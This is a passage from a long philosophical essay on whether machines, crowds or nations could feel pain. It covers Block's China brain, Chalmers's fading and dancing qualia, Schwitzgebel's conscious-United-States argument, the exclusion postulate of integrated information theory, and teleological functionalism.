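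In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan (2009) makes the more general claim that every objection to experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in humans. He calls this the goose-gander thesis. Block would answer that the cases differ because we already know that humans have qualia. That is true, but it may not be enough to defend the intuition. Suppose a man can't see how anything as heavy as a ship could float, and then he watches a wooden ship float. He has learned that his sense of what can float is unreliable, so he should trust it less when someone describes an iron ship.

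Lycan's reply is the kind of explanation Block invited, because it suggests why the robot would seem to lack feeling even if it had some. But it gives no reason to think that the robot does feel something. A microbe's-eye view would also hide the overall pattern of a city's traffic, and traffic doesn't feel pain.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) tries to give a reason in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Like Mandik's later argument for robot pain, his involves replacing neurons with chips, but he considers in more detail what would happen during the replacement. Suppose a robot has a silicon chip in place of each of your neurons, and each chip does exactly what the neuron did, but the robot feels nothing. Then imagine a series of systems between you and the robot, each with a few more chips than the last. In his example, you are at a basketball game with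 a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow.

If you have the headache and the robot doesn't, the headache must disappear somewhere in the series. It might stop suddenly, but then exchanging a single neuron for a chip and back again could switch a whole experience off and on, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Otherwise the experience fades, and a system in the middle, whom he calls Joe, must have only a trace of it left. Joe complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge, and he admires bright red uniforms that look pale pink to him.

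Joe reasons as well as you do and is paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience doesn't fade. In that case, the robot at the end of the series has the same headache as you, and the original supposition was false.

The same argument works with little men. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) had already imagined them taking over from the neurons of a man called Fred. By a late stage, most of the men no longer handle neurons but listen to one another and call out the states their neurons would have been in. Those at the edges still adjust the nerves that enter and leave Fred's "brain". Chalmers adds that the men could gradually take over one another's work, each keeping a written record for every neuron he had replaced, until one man did everything. If the headache never fades during these changes, the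 man and his papers end up supporting it, though the man doesn't feel it himself.

Searle imagined a different result. As the chips replace your neurons, you realize you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could constitute this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons do what they would have done without the chips, and the chips do what the replaced neurons would have done.

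A more serious objection comes from patients who are badly wrong about their own experience. Some blind people believe they can see. Chalmers says these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is normal. In his replies in the 2019 collection, Block cites people who systematically deny that one side of their body is paralysed as evidence that beliefs about experience can differ greatly from experience itself. Neither case is quite like Joe's. But Chalmers counts Joe as unimpaired because Joe's functional organization is normal. Someone who thinks feeling depends on living tissue could say that losing half his neurons has impaired Joe's access to his own feelings in a way that no test of his reasoning would reveal.

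In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen gives a recent reply that doesn't require anyone to be so badly mistaken. It assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure. If so, the replacements might take Joe from being clearly conscious to being a borderline case, with no definite answer to whether he is conscious at all. He would then not be someone who definitely has a faint headache and wrongly calls it a strong one. The reply depends on the assumption of holistic structure, because without it some feelings could fade while the rest of Joe's experience stayed clear.

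Chalmers's further argument, "dancing qualia", uses colours but also works for pain. If neurons produce a headache and chips don't, then replacing the brain a tenth at a time must produce a noticeable change in at least one of the ten steps. Surgeons could install both the neurons and the chips for that step, with a switch between them. Flicking the switch would make your headache come and go, or at least change noticeably in strength, but you would behave as if nothing had happened. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes, because the change would happen while you were attending to the headache. But someone who believes in ersatz pain can accept the result, since your beliefs would match your feelings only when the neurons were connected.

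These arguments concern what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that absent qualia are intelligible and may be logically possible, and that their logical possibility would refute the view that feelings are identical to functional states, which is the functionalism Block attacked. If Chalmers's arguments succeed, the right organization is enough for pain in our world because a law of nature connects the two. Mogensen notes that the arguments leave open whether anything except neurons and similar cells could realize that organization.

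### One man per neuron or one man per square

Chalmers's argument applies to men who replace neurons. It is much less clear that it applies to the men in Block's original robot, who each handle a square of a machine table. Suppose the last man in Chalmers's series records the states of three neurons separately, as "on", "off" and "on". He could instead number the eight possible combinations and write one number on a card. The robot would behave as before, but it would no longer have the separate parts that Chalmers requires for having the same organization.

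If the robot's feelings faded as the man merged more of his records, its beliefs might fade too, and in that case it would not be like Joe, who has sound beliefs but faint feelings. Merging all the records would leave Block's single state card. So a functionalist could accept Chalmers's argument for the neuron-men and still deny that the original robot feels anything.

Block's intuition is less clear about the neuron-men. *Troubles with Functionalism* says in a note that intuition "seems to founder" on a device in which each of a billion men simulates one neuron. Chalmers's argument is therefore strongest for a robot Block was already unsure about and weakest for the one Block mainly used.

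A functionalist who makes this distinction follows a general policy of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. If a system really is very unlike us mentally, they say, we should look for a functional role that it lacks. They apply this to a version of Searle's Chinese room in which the man is called Tex. Tex and his rulebook don't understand the Chinese word for "book", because they can respond only to the word, not to books. Once the system includes a robot with eyes and limbs, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think the system does understand, although Tex still doesn't. For example, the robot may believe that it is entering Kowloon even if Tex has never heard of the place.

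The little men's robot already has eyes and limbs, so any missing role must be internal. The best candidate is a set of separate states for pain, hunger and belief that can vary independently and affect one another. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson limit their discussion of these cases to states such as belief, so they don't claim that filling such roles would be enough for feeling. Their policy is also risky, because if every counterexample only shows that we left out a role, no counterexample could ever refute functionalism. We need some other reason to think that the role matters. We have one for separate states, because people can be hungry and in pain at once, and morphine can change one aspect of a pain without changing the other.

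The functionalist could also describe the system in finer detail. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia* (1996) argues that defenders of absent qualia oversimplify functional analysis, which need not stop at the level of thought. But if the new description mentions only causal relations, another crowd of little men could satisfy it. In 1980 Block thought that basing the description on physiology would take functionalists "far too deep into human chauvinism".

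Block has since given biology a larger role. Replying to Tye in 2019, he said that the robot run by outside people has no experience because it lacks the biological mechanisms that underlie experience. In the same volume he also denied that we have any conception of how to find out that such a system is conscious. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) describes a later paper in which Block distinguishes the brain's computations from the biological processes that carry them out. He thinks theorists have neglected the possibility that those processes are necessary for consciousness. He admits that someone might describe them as computations too, but argues that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation.

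Phillips asks why biology should be the level that matters. Block's main reason for exempting brains from his doubt was that we know we have both brains and qualia. But we also know that we process information and consist of elementary particles, and that we have qualia. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the evidence, which would favour information processing over biology. On that view, if the little men reproduced the way your brain processes information when you have a headache, the robot would have the same headache, whatever the little men were made of.

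## The population of China as a brain

*Troubles with Functionalism* then replaces the little men in the robot's head with the people of China. This became Block's most famous case, but writers had already imagined crowds working as machines. Dneprov's Soviet short story *The Game* (1961) describes fourteen hundred young mathematicians sitting in rows in a stadium. For about four hours, each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day a professor explains that they have been the memory cells and switches of a Ural computer. Together they translated all but the last word of a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese.

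The professor concludes that machines can't think. One of the mathematicians objects that nobody said a single neuron has thoughts. This is close to Lycan's later reply about the robot. The professor answers that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts", and the mathematician sits down. He gives up too easily, since the professor has only mocked him. But the story is still a weak objection to functionalism, because the crowd copies a translation program, and a functionalist can deny that such a program has a mind.

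Lawrence Davis applied the idea to pain in a talk at MIT in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which relies on Dennett's report, Davis took any functionalist theory of pain and imagined a system that implements it with telephone lines and offices full of people instead of nerve fibres. The system might be a giant robot with a large staff inside. If the theory is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the staff perform the functions the theory specifies, even if they take no interest in their work.

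Block's version followed in 1978, and he credits the basic idea to Putnam. He supposes that we convert the government of China to functionalism and persuade its officials to realize a human mind for an hour. Each citizen gets a two-way radio that links him to other citizens and to an artificial body like the robot's. Satellites visible from all over the country replace the notice board and display the letter for the current state.

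### How much a billion people can do

In Block's text, each citizen takes over one little man's square of the machine table. Many people remember a different version, like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each citizen plays the part of a neuron. When his phone rings, he calls every number on a list, so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain.

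Block chose China because it had a billion inhabitants, and he says only that perhaps a billion are enough. He doesn't work out what a table with a billion squares could describe. The table has one square for each pairing of state and input, so the number of states is a billion divided by the number of inputs. The system's only record of its past is its current state, and a system with 2^n states can store n bits.

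| Inputs the system can tell apart | States that a billion squares allow | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 million | About 29 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 20 bits |
| 1 million | 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| 1 billion | 1 | None |

With a thousand inputs, the system has a million states. That is enough to store a six-digit number, but it leaves no room for anything else, such as which foot is sore. A thousand inputs is also a small number. Block counts impulses in the sensory nerves as inputs, and ten nerve fibres that can each fire or stay silent give 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. Thirty fibres give more than a billion patterns, so China wouldn't have enough people for even one state.

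A table of a billion squares is therefore a sparse description compared with one of a human being. Even if every citizen took on a thousand squares, the system could store only a nine-digit number instead of a six-digit one. Storing 32 typed characters, at 8 bits each, would take 2^256 states. With a thousand inputs, the table would need about 10^80 squares, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

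Block says in the end that he needs only a possible system, not a practical one, so none of this refutes him. But it does affect what we can learn from the intuition. The crowd we can picture, with its radios and satellites, doesn't come close to realizing anyone's machine table, so a functionalist can agree that it feels nothing. A crowd that did would be too big to picture, and it isn't obvious that our reaction to the small crowd carries over to it.

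Very few of the people would do anything. If the system takes one step a second, at most 3,600 of the billion people use their radios in an hour, and the rest only watch the sky. Their squares still count as part of the system, but the image of a whole nation busy at once belongs to the version in which each person plays a neuron.

### Only one state at a time

Block and Fodor had already criticized the theory that each mental state is one state in a machine table, in *What Psychological States are Not* (1972). They pointed out that an animal's behavior often depends on several mental states at once, such as what it is feeling and thinking. A system is in only one table state at a time, so if the theory were true, pain and fear could never combine to make an animal run.

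Block and Fodor suggested modelling an organism as several automata that run side by side and communicate. They accepted that one can always merge these automata into one that does the same things, but they denied that the set and the single automaton could both be the best description of the organism.

Merging an automaton that has ten levels of pain with one that has ten levels of hunger produces an automaton with 100 states. Severe pain is then a group of ten states in the table, one for each level of hunger, rather than a single state. With twenty mental states that are each either on or off, the merged table needs 2^20 states, slightly more than the million that China can implement with a thousand inputs. When the system's hunger ends while its pain continues, the satellites show a different letter, and nothing that could be the pain stays the same in China.

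A functionalist could still identify severe pain with the group of ten. This would also help with another of Block and Fodor's objections, that table states are too finely divided. A table state depends on exactly which outputs and next states follow from it. If you would most probably say "damn" on stubbing your toe and your neighbour would say "darn", the two of you are in different states. Any state that leads to one of these differs from any state that leads to the other, and so on back through the table. If every state can eventually lead to every other, you and your neighbour have no states in common. On this theory your neighbour could not share your pain, although the Chinese system could if it responded exactly as you do.

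Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, says that Block and Fodor's paper definitely refuted the machine-table theory, which rarely happens to a philosophical theory. Block and Fodor were a little more cautious and called their arguments, taken together, "fairly decisive". They thought that only one of the arguments, an early version of the worry about absent qualia, also applied to functionalism in the broad sense.

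Block used the people of China to argue against the theory that a feeling is a single table state, a theory he had already given good reasons to abandon. But he meant the case to count against every kind of functionalism. For that, the crowd should have separate parts for pain, hunger and fear, which it has if people stand in for neurons.

### One person for each neuron

China has too few people for this version, in which each person plays one neuron. A common estimate is that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, and China has about 1.4 billion people, so this version would need about sixty times China's population. In his own note about it, Block supposes a billion little men and a billion neurons.

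With this change, even a billion people have 2^1,000,000,000 possible states if each can be on or off independently of the others. They can store a billion bits, 50 million times as much as they could by taking a square each. Injury could also change what some of them are doing without affecting the rest.

Block admits that intuition falters on this version. He attributes this to the device being like you in its psychological mechanisms, though unlike you in its neurological ones except at a very abstract level. If he is right, our intuitions respond to how a system is organized. The number of people can't explain the difference, because both crowds contain a billion. This supports functionalists who ask for a richer description, as long as they mean more separate, interacting parts and not just a bigger table.

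It supports them only up to a point. Someone who is no longer sure that the crowd feels nothing hasn't yet been given a reason to think it is in pain. *Troubles with Functionalism* also describes a system in which little men carry out the basic steps of human psychology. One of them produces items from a list, for example, and another checks whether they match something else. Block grants that there is good reason to think this system remembers things, but he finds its feelings perhaps as doubtful as those of the original robot. This is hard to reconcile with his note. If likeness to our psychological mechanisms weakens our intuition about the neuron-men, it should weaken it here too.

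Some philosophers would give the intuition no weight in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a story by David Cole in which each of his neurons is conscious and knows exactly what it is doing. Cole thinks the neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English.

### Too slow, too brief and too easily flooded

Block answers several objections to the Chinese system, including the objection that it would be too slow to detect ordinary events before they ended, or to talk or play bridge with anyone. He asks us to imagine creatures who look almost lifeless until we watch them in time-lapse films, where we see them chatting. They are saying that they can make sense of us only in slow-motion films. He thinks it would be crude behaviourism to deny that they have minds because of their pace.

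That seems right about minds, but the artificial body would react too slowly. If your own table takes ten steps a second and China takes one, an hour of China's work covers six minutes of your life. When the body tripped, it would hit the ground before it could put out a hand. It would need slower surroundings, or engineers to supply nerve signals at a pace the crowd could handle. China could still follow the table, because the table includes no speeds. A functionalist could add speeds to the description, but would then have to explain why a pain that unfolded ten times more slowly would not be a pain.

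Another objection is that nothing can be functionally equivalent to you for just an hour. Your functional organization determines, for example, how you would react to a week of reading only the *Reader's Digest*, but the system would have stopped running by then. Block replies that the system only has to satisfy the table's conditionals during the hour, so it doesn't need to run for the week.

The last objection is that a flood on the Yangtze would throw the system into confusion but wouldn't do that to you. Block compares the flood to a bomb in a computer. A bomb would stop the computer from realizing its table, but a computer without one still realizes it.

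Block counts activity in sense organs as input, so someone might answer that the flood is different because it acts through the senses of the people in its way. Block replies that whoever describes a system can choose its boundaries, and he counts only the nerves of the artificial body as input. A flood in Chongqing (Block's Chungking) is then an event inside the system, like a stroke in your brain, and no one thinks your machine table has to include an entry for strokes. If the boundaries were drawn so that the citizens' own senses provided inputs, the system would have a different table and would not be equivalent to you. According to Block, functionalism requires only that a thing with a mind has the right table under some choice of inputs and outputs.

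This is a fair reply, but it leaves functionalists a lot of freedom. If some choice of edges is enough, a nation might already have the right organization without anyone handing out radios.

### The United States

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that if materialism is true, the United States probably has its own stream of experience, in addition to the experiences of its citizens. By materialism he means the view that people are conscious because the matter they are made of has the right organization.

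His argument starts from rabbits, which most materialists take to be conscious. Most of them would also accept consciousness in aliens who behaved very much as we do, whatever their bodies were like. Schwitzgebel describes two such species:

- The supersquids have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. They can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea without any break in their thinking.
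- The antheads look like woolly mammoths and make excellent conversation, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. They love Shakespeare, but no single insect has any idea who he was.

If these aliens are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals. Schwitzgebel calls the refusal to accept this "contiguism" and compares it to racism. He then imagines simpler relatives of the aliens, about as clever as rabbits. If rabbits are conscious, these should be too, so a group doesn't have to be very intelligent to be conscious. He argues that the United States is at least as good a candidate. In *New Paper in Draft* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), a blog post about an early version of the paper, he mentions that the country's internal representations respond to its surroundings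 and that it reports on and criticizes itself.

Block's example needed a nation that matched one particular person, whereas Schwitzgebel takes the United States as it is and asks whether it has the general features that materialists usually consider enough for consciousness. His argument is therefore more about liberalism, meaning how widely a theory attributes consciousness, than about absent qualia. If self-monitoring, goals and a lot of internal communication are enough for consciousness, a country that has them would seem to be conscious.

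One reply is that a country isn't an organism, because it has no life cycle and doesn't reproduce. Schwitzgebel answers that people readily imagine conscious androids and brains in vats, which aren't organisms in that sense either. Human beings might also learn to live for a very long time and stop having children, and this wouldn't make them lose consciousness.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, tries to avoid the conclusion that the United States is probably conscious by adding a principle about when a group of conscious members can itself be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that the principle may not exclude the groups that actually exist. He also thinks the principle is ad hoc, and finds it odd that it would make a group's consciousness depend on details of its members'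 inner structure.

A simpler reply is that when the United States publishes a report on its economy, the economists who wrote it understand it, and their understanding explains the report without a further mind. When an anthead discusses *Hamlet*, no insect understands a word of it, so any understanding has to belong to the whole animal. Schwitzgebel allows the insects to be as clever as people and thinks this wouldn't affect the argument. But he adds that the anthead's behaviour would still emerge from the whole system in roughly the same way, and it is doubtful that a government report does.

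Even if the argument that the United States is conscious works, it doesn't show that the country feels pain. A country can lose a war or suffer a famine, and millions of its people can be in agony, without anything in the country as a whole having the role that pain has in a person. A functionalist convinced that the United States is conscious would still need a description of pain to decide whether the country is ever in pain.

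Schwitzgebel doesn't insist on the conclusion. He says one could accept it, give up materialism, look for a good reason to resist it, or take it as a reason to distrust this style of metaphysics.

### What people say about companies

Block and Schwitzgebel both rely on what people find absurd, which psychologists can test. Knobe and Prinz (2008), in *Intuitions about consciousness*, asked people to rate sentences about the mental states of a company called Acme Corporation. Scientific American reports that people were willing to apply some psychological concepts to Acme but balked at saying that it was getting depressed or "experiencing great joy". Knobe and Prinz concluded that when people ascribe conscious feelings to something, they are especially sensitive to what it is physically like, not only how it functions.

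If so, ordinary people make roughly the same distinction as Block, who thinks functional organization is a better guide to beliefs than to feelings. But the results were less tidy. Scientific American lists "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue Internet advertising" among the sentences that people rejected, but Knobe and Prinz say in a note to their paper that it got surprisingly high ratings, and that they ran a quick follow-up to find out how much the word "experiencing" mattered.

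They also compared sentences that ascribed an emotion to the company with sentences that said it *felt* the emotion, and people accepted only the first kind. Sytsma and Machery found no significant difference in a similar comparison, and later studies with stricter designs haven't reproduced the general result either.

Sytsma and Machery have a more basic objection to the design. A company differs from a person in behaviour and organization as well as in what it is made of. People might deny that Acme is depressed because nothing in it does what depression does in a person, which is what a functionalist would say. To separate these explanations, researchers need to describe things that match in behaviour and function and see whether people still ascribe different mental states to them. They also need to test the same sentences about feelings with individual people as the subjects, because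 the wording may sound odd whoever it describes.

The Acme studies therefore don't test Block's intuition, because Acme isn't functionally equivalent to a human being. A closer test would be to tell people that a crowd matched a human being in every functional respect, then ask whether the crowd could be in pain. Sytsma asked people why they thought a simple robot couldn't feel pain, and they mostly said that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. Block could take these answers as a sign that people sense what pain depends on, but Schwitzgebel could just as easily call them another prejudice about bodies.

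## Tiny people, Martians and the search for a further condition

When people told Sytsma that a robot can't feel pain because it is metal, they were requiring something beyond what the robot does. Functionalists can add requirements too. They might say that the right organization produces pain only if the system's parts have no feelings of their own, or only if the system processes information as we do, or only if its states have a purpose.

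### No feeling parts

Putnam already had a rule against parts that each have the kind of organization pain requires. He was thinking of swarms of bees, but the rule also seems to exclude the robot with little men in its head and the population of China, since the men and the citizens can feel pain themselves. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block tries several ways of wording it:

- **Not all the parts may have a sentient creature's organization.** This doesn't exclude the robot, because its mechanical body and sense organs are parts too, and they have no such organization.
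- **No part at all may have it.** This excludes the robot, but it also implies that pregnant women can't feel pain, and nor can anyone with a sentient parasite.
- **No part may have it and also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization.** A woman's mind doesn't depend on the foetus in this way, so she can feel pain after all. The robot does depend on its little men, so it can't.

In Block's counterexample to the last version, matter in a distant part of the universe is infinitely divisible, and some of the people there are much smaller than our electrons. They discover our kind of matter and spend a few hundred years imitating it. They build ships about the size of electrons, protons and other particles, and fly them to match those particles' movements exactly. Each ship has a generator to give off the right radiation and a staff of experts on our physics. Together the ships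 make up huge masses of stuff that behaves just like oxygen and carbon.

You then arrive, notice nothing odd and set up a colony. You breathe the "oxygen" and eat plants grown from the "carbon". Because your body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, within a few years you are made mostly of tiny people in ships.

The crews now play a crucial role in your organization, since your brain would stop working if they flew badly. The amended rule therefore implies that you can no longer feel pain, which Block thinks is plainly wrong. He points out that, as far as anyone knows, a change affects the mind only if it alters the electrochemical workings of the synapses, and your synapses work as before.

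He also checks whether irrelevant details influence our reaction. The original story is about you, and the change is gradual, so he imagines instead that your spouse's parents made the journey and that your spouse has consisted of tiny people since birth. In another version, the crews deliberately try to copy your functional organization. Neither version changes his intuition much.

The story also counts against the easy explanation that the robot seems mindless because its head already contains too many minds. The little men may get bored or excited, and may reorganize their work to give themselves more leisure. But after the journey you contain far more minds than the robot does. Block suggests that the relevant difference is how the small minds contribute to the whole. The crews change only your microphysics, and no psychologist or neurophysiologist could detect the change, whereas the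 little men replace your nervous system and perhaps your psychology.

Putnam could reword his rule again to exclude the little men and allow the crews, but Block says this would be "most ad hoc". Block also points to surgery that cuts the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain to stop epilepsy from spreading. Afterwards, each half seems to have the organization of a sentient being, and people who have lost one half altogether remain sentient. A defender of Putnam might say that half a brain isn't organized like a whole person. Block answers that it might be organized like a whole Martian, if Martians have many more sense organs and muscles than we do. The rule would then imply that people can feel pain only after losing half their brain.

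Putnam's rule has another limitation, which is that it excludes only systems with feeling parts. If engineers replaced each of the robot's little men with an electrical relay that pressed the same button and changed the same card, the robot would still realize your machine table. It would no longer have any feeling parts, so the rule would no longer rule out its having your headache. Yet it would be strange if replacing the men gave the robot a headache. Putnam's rule may exclude crowds, but it doesn't exclude devices that seem too simple to suffer, such as the "ouch" machine and the toy arm over the hot plate, because they have no feeling parts either.

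### The exclusion postulate

Integrated information theory has a similar rule, called the exclusion postulate. When one integrated system lies inside another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Unlike Putnam's rule, this one can favour the whole over its parts. Each little man's brain presumably integrates far more information than a crowd that shares one state card, so the men would be conscious and the robot would not. But if someone connected the men closely enough, the robot would become conscious and the men would lose their experience.

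Schwitzgebel finds Tononi's reasons for the postulate weak. Tononi argues that it would be absurd for a further mind to appear whenever two people talk. But he already accepts that a photodiode might have a tiny amount of consciousness, so it is unclear why he should trust common sense about groups. He also appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to. Schwitzgebel replies that this principle is hard to apply to wholes and their parts. For example, nobody would say that a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary addition to its proton and electron.

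He also describes an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate integrates more information than any one voter's brain. The postulate implies that every voter would then lose consciousness. Because this would happen as soon as the electorate passed that threshold, a single postal ballot could be enough to cause it. A voter with a toothache would stop feeling it when a stranger voted, even though she was still asking for aspirin and nothing in her brain had changed.

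Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, objects that the rule only replaces one set of odd consequences with another. The rule also conflicts with a principle that most materialists find attractive, namely that beings broadly alike in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history shouldn't differ radically in whether they are conscious.

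### A robot with our psychology

Block's explanation of the space travel story suggests a different requirement. If the little men's robot seems mindless because it doesn't work inside as we do, a functionalist can require that a system work that way. Psychofunctionalists already require this, because their description includes everything that scientific psychology finds true of us.

Part of Block's argument does not apply to a robot built to satisfy their description, because every psychological theory that is true of you is also true of the robot, which gives us an independent reason to think it has a mind. This is why Block grants that such a robot can remember things. If remembering a phone number consists in storing something like a sentence, one of the little men can store it.

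The same reasoning would apply to a headache only if psychology could explain what a headache feels like. Block doubts that it can, because psychologists explain an ability by dividing it into simpler operations, and dividing those further, until they reach operations that only a physiologist can explain. He compares this with a computer that has just two basic instructions, one of which adds 1 to a stored number. A program can show how the computer multiplies, but explaining how it adds 1 requires a wiring diagram. If how pain feels depends on the brain's "wiring", a system could share all our psychology and still not feel pain.

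Block found that the existing psychology of pain consisted of physiology, some descriptive studies and psychophysics, which measures how sensations vary with stimuli. For example, a volunteer might rate the pain from a hot plate at different temperatures. The robot would give the same ratings as you whether or not it had qualia, so Block concludes that we can't learn what qualia are from such experiments. But this assumes that a system could match us psychologically and feel nothing, which a psychofunctionalist denies. If that is impossible, you and the robot may give the same ratings because you feel the same. Block explains where a missing feeling could be, but gives no new reason to think that the robot lacks one.

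Block has a better reply to the argument that psychology must be able to explain what pain is because pain is in its domain. He says the explanation of why water is liquid came from subatomic physics, though people might have expected it to come from chemists. Finding a psychological process that always accompanies pain wouldn't settle the matter either, because two different properties can be correlated by a known law, as thermal and electrical conductivity are.

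Block also applies the functionalist's method to physics, replacing "proton" and "antiproton" in a theory of particles with variables, as in a Ramsey sentence. According to Block, the two have mirror-image roles in the theory, so we can't tell from the rewritten version which variable stands for which. A definition based on it would make being a proton and being an antiproton the same property. Yet a proton and an antiproton annihilate each other, unlike two protons. Psychofunctionalists can answer that particles are more than their causal relations but mental states are not. Block accepts that this answer is consistent, but they then need an argument for it, since it doesn't follow from the way science treats other things.

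### Martians who enjoy our films

Requiring our psychology also excludes too much. Lewis's Martian had pain in a different material, but Block's Martians process information differently. They behave roughly as we do, read our novels, trade with us and argue with our scientists. Then psychologists from both planets compare notes and find that the two species differ as if their designers had made opposite choices wherever they could:

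- Some abilities are innate in one species and learned in the other.
- One brain uses a lot of memory to save calculation, and the other calculates more to save memory.
- One species reasons with a few axioms and many rules of inference, and the other with many axioms and a few rules.

If mental states are the states that human psychology describes, the Martians have none. Block calls this "crude human chauvinism". He thinks it would be perfectly clear, at least in many versions of the story, that the Martians think, want things and enjoy themselves. It should be just as clear that they can feel pain. If a Martian screamed after falling off a ladder, we would take her to be in pain without first finding out how many axioms she used.

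This is consistent with what Block said about the robot. He treated differences in inner processing as a reason for doubt when our *only* reason to believe a system has a mind is that somebody built it to match us, and nobody built the Martians for that purpose.

But memory can replace calculation only up to a point. A creature that used as much memory and as little calculation as possible would be the look-up robot, which Block considers as unintelligent as a toaster. He therefore allows that the Martians may not count as having minds in every version of the story, and that in some versions there may be no fact of the matter. So we still need to know how different from ours the processing can be before it stops supporting pain, and we can't learn that from the robot or the Martians.

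Pelczar drops the requirement completely. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, he argues that a brain's inner wiring doesn't matter, provided that its outputs depend on its inputs as yours do. His version of the look-up robot is a computer that searches spreadsheets for its responses, and he holds that it would think as you do and, by a law of nature, feel as you do. His view doesn't deny Martians pain just because they are wired differently, but he has to accept that a computer searching spreadsheets could be in agony.

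### Universal psychology

To avoid chauvinism, Block suggests a "universal psychology" that covers every creature with a mind. Pain would then be whatever state has the right place in that theory. Humans, octopuses and Martians could all be in pain, but the original robot run by little men might not be.

To develop such a theory, we would have to know which creatures it should cover. We can't use behaviourism or commonsense functionalism to decide, because universal psychology would then be no better justified than the theory we used. Block thinks we might begin with the creatures that seem to have minds, look for laws that apply to most of them, and revise the list as we go. Biologists and linguists started in much the same way, and their rough first lists turned out to be good enough.

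Block expects complications even if this works. We might need a whole family of concepts in place of belief and another in place of desire. The theory would partly depend on which creatures we happened to meet first, and many possible creatures would remain unclear cases. Life in the universe may also vary too much for any such theory. He says that the problem of chauvinism vanishes if universal psychology is possible, but that we can't yet tell whether it is.

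A theory of pain would have to do more than avoid chauvinism, though. If qualia are outside human psychology, they will still be outside a psychology that also covers Martians. That psychology would only give us a more general account of what pain does.

### A state with a job

William Lycan, who also defended the robot against Block, and the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober thought functionalists should use the biological notion of function instead of the mathematical one. In mathematics, a function pairs inputs with outputs, as a machine table does, whereas in biology it is a job. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to this "teleological" functionalism, a state is a pain only if its job is to signal damage and get the creature to protect itself.

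This requirement easily excludes Putnam's rock, since nothing in a rock is there to signal damage. It probably excludes Bolivia's economy too, because the payment that corresponds to a stubbed toe is there to imitate the sheik, not to warn Bolivia of anything.

The usual objection is that a creature could have the right organization by accident. In Donald Davidson's example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, which walks off and behaves as he would. If states get their functions from natural selection, as many philosophers of biology think, the copy's states have no functions, because it has no ancestors. It would then feel no pain if it stubbed its toe.

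The copy's history does matter in some ways. *Troubles with Functionalism* mentions a man who remembers his bar mitzvah and a newly made duplicate of him, who can't remember one because he never had one. Block therefore limits functionalism to "narrow" mental states, which depend only on what is inside the person. Pain seems to be one of these. A burn from a lamp isn't sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it, but it can be just as sore.

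A teleological functionalist could insist that the copy feels nothing, or say that states get their functions in some other way. The table compares several possibilities, using the toy arm that learns to avoid a hot plate as the example.

| What gives a state its job | Does the arm's damage signal have one? | Does the copy's pain have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No |
| Natural selection or a designer | Yes | No |
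| Protecting the thing it belongs to | Yes | Yes |
| Helping to keep a living body alive | No | Yes |

Most people would want "no" for the arm and "yes" for the copy, and only the last row gives both answers. Requiring natural selection excludes the arm only because of how the arm in the example came about. A programmer could wire up a thousand arms at random, discard those that melted, copy the rest with small changes, and repeat this until every arm avoided the plate. The sensor would then have its function because of a kind of selection, but it is hard to believe that the arms would have started to suffer in the process.

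The last row works because it mentions a living body, but it doesn't give a sufficient condition. Plants also have signals that respond to wounds and help keep them alive, and few people think plants are in pain. A functionalist who accepts this row must still explain what organization a living thing needs in order to be in pain, and why life should matter.

### How much detail to require of other species

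Scientists face the same choice when they apply a theory of human consciousness to other species. Shevlin calls this the specificity problem in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a summary of his paper, gives examples. If a global workspace makes humans conscious, does an animal's workspace also need planning, self-awareness or memory of past events? If consciousness requires a creature to represent its own mental states, is it enough for the creature to distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world, or does it need something closer to our understanding of minds?

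Shevlin considers several responses:

- **Conservatism** requires most or all of what the theory finds in humans, so perhaps only a few other species are conscious.
- **Liberalism** counts anything that fits the theory in its most general form. Computers that keep their clocks in step over a network share information globally in a very simple way, so they might count.
- **Incrementalism** says that animals can be conscious to different degrees.
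- **Rejectionism**, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends, says that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious.

Conservatism has the same fault as requiring Block's Martians to have human psychology. Rejectionism may be tolerable about workspaces, but it is much harder to accept about pain, because there is surely a fact about whether an injured, howling dog is hurting.

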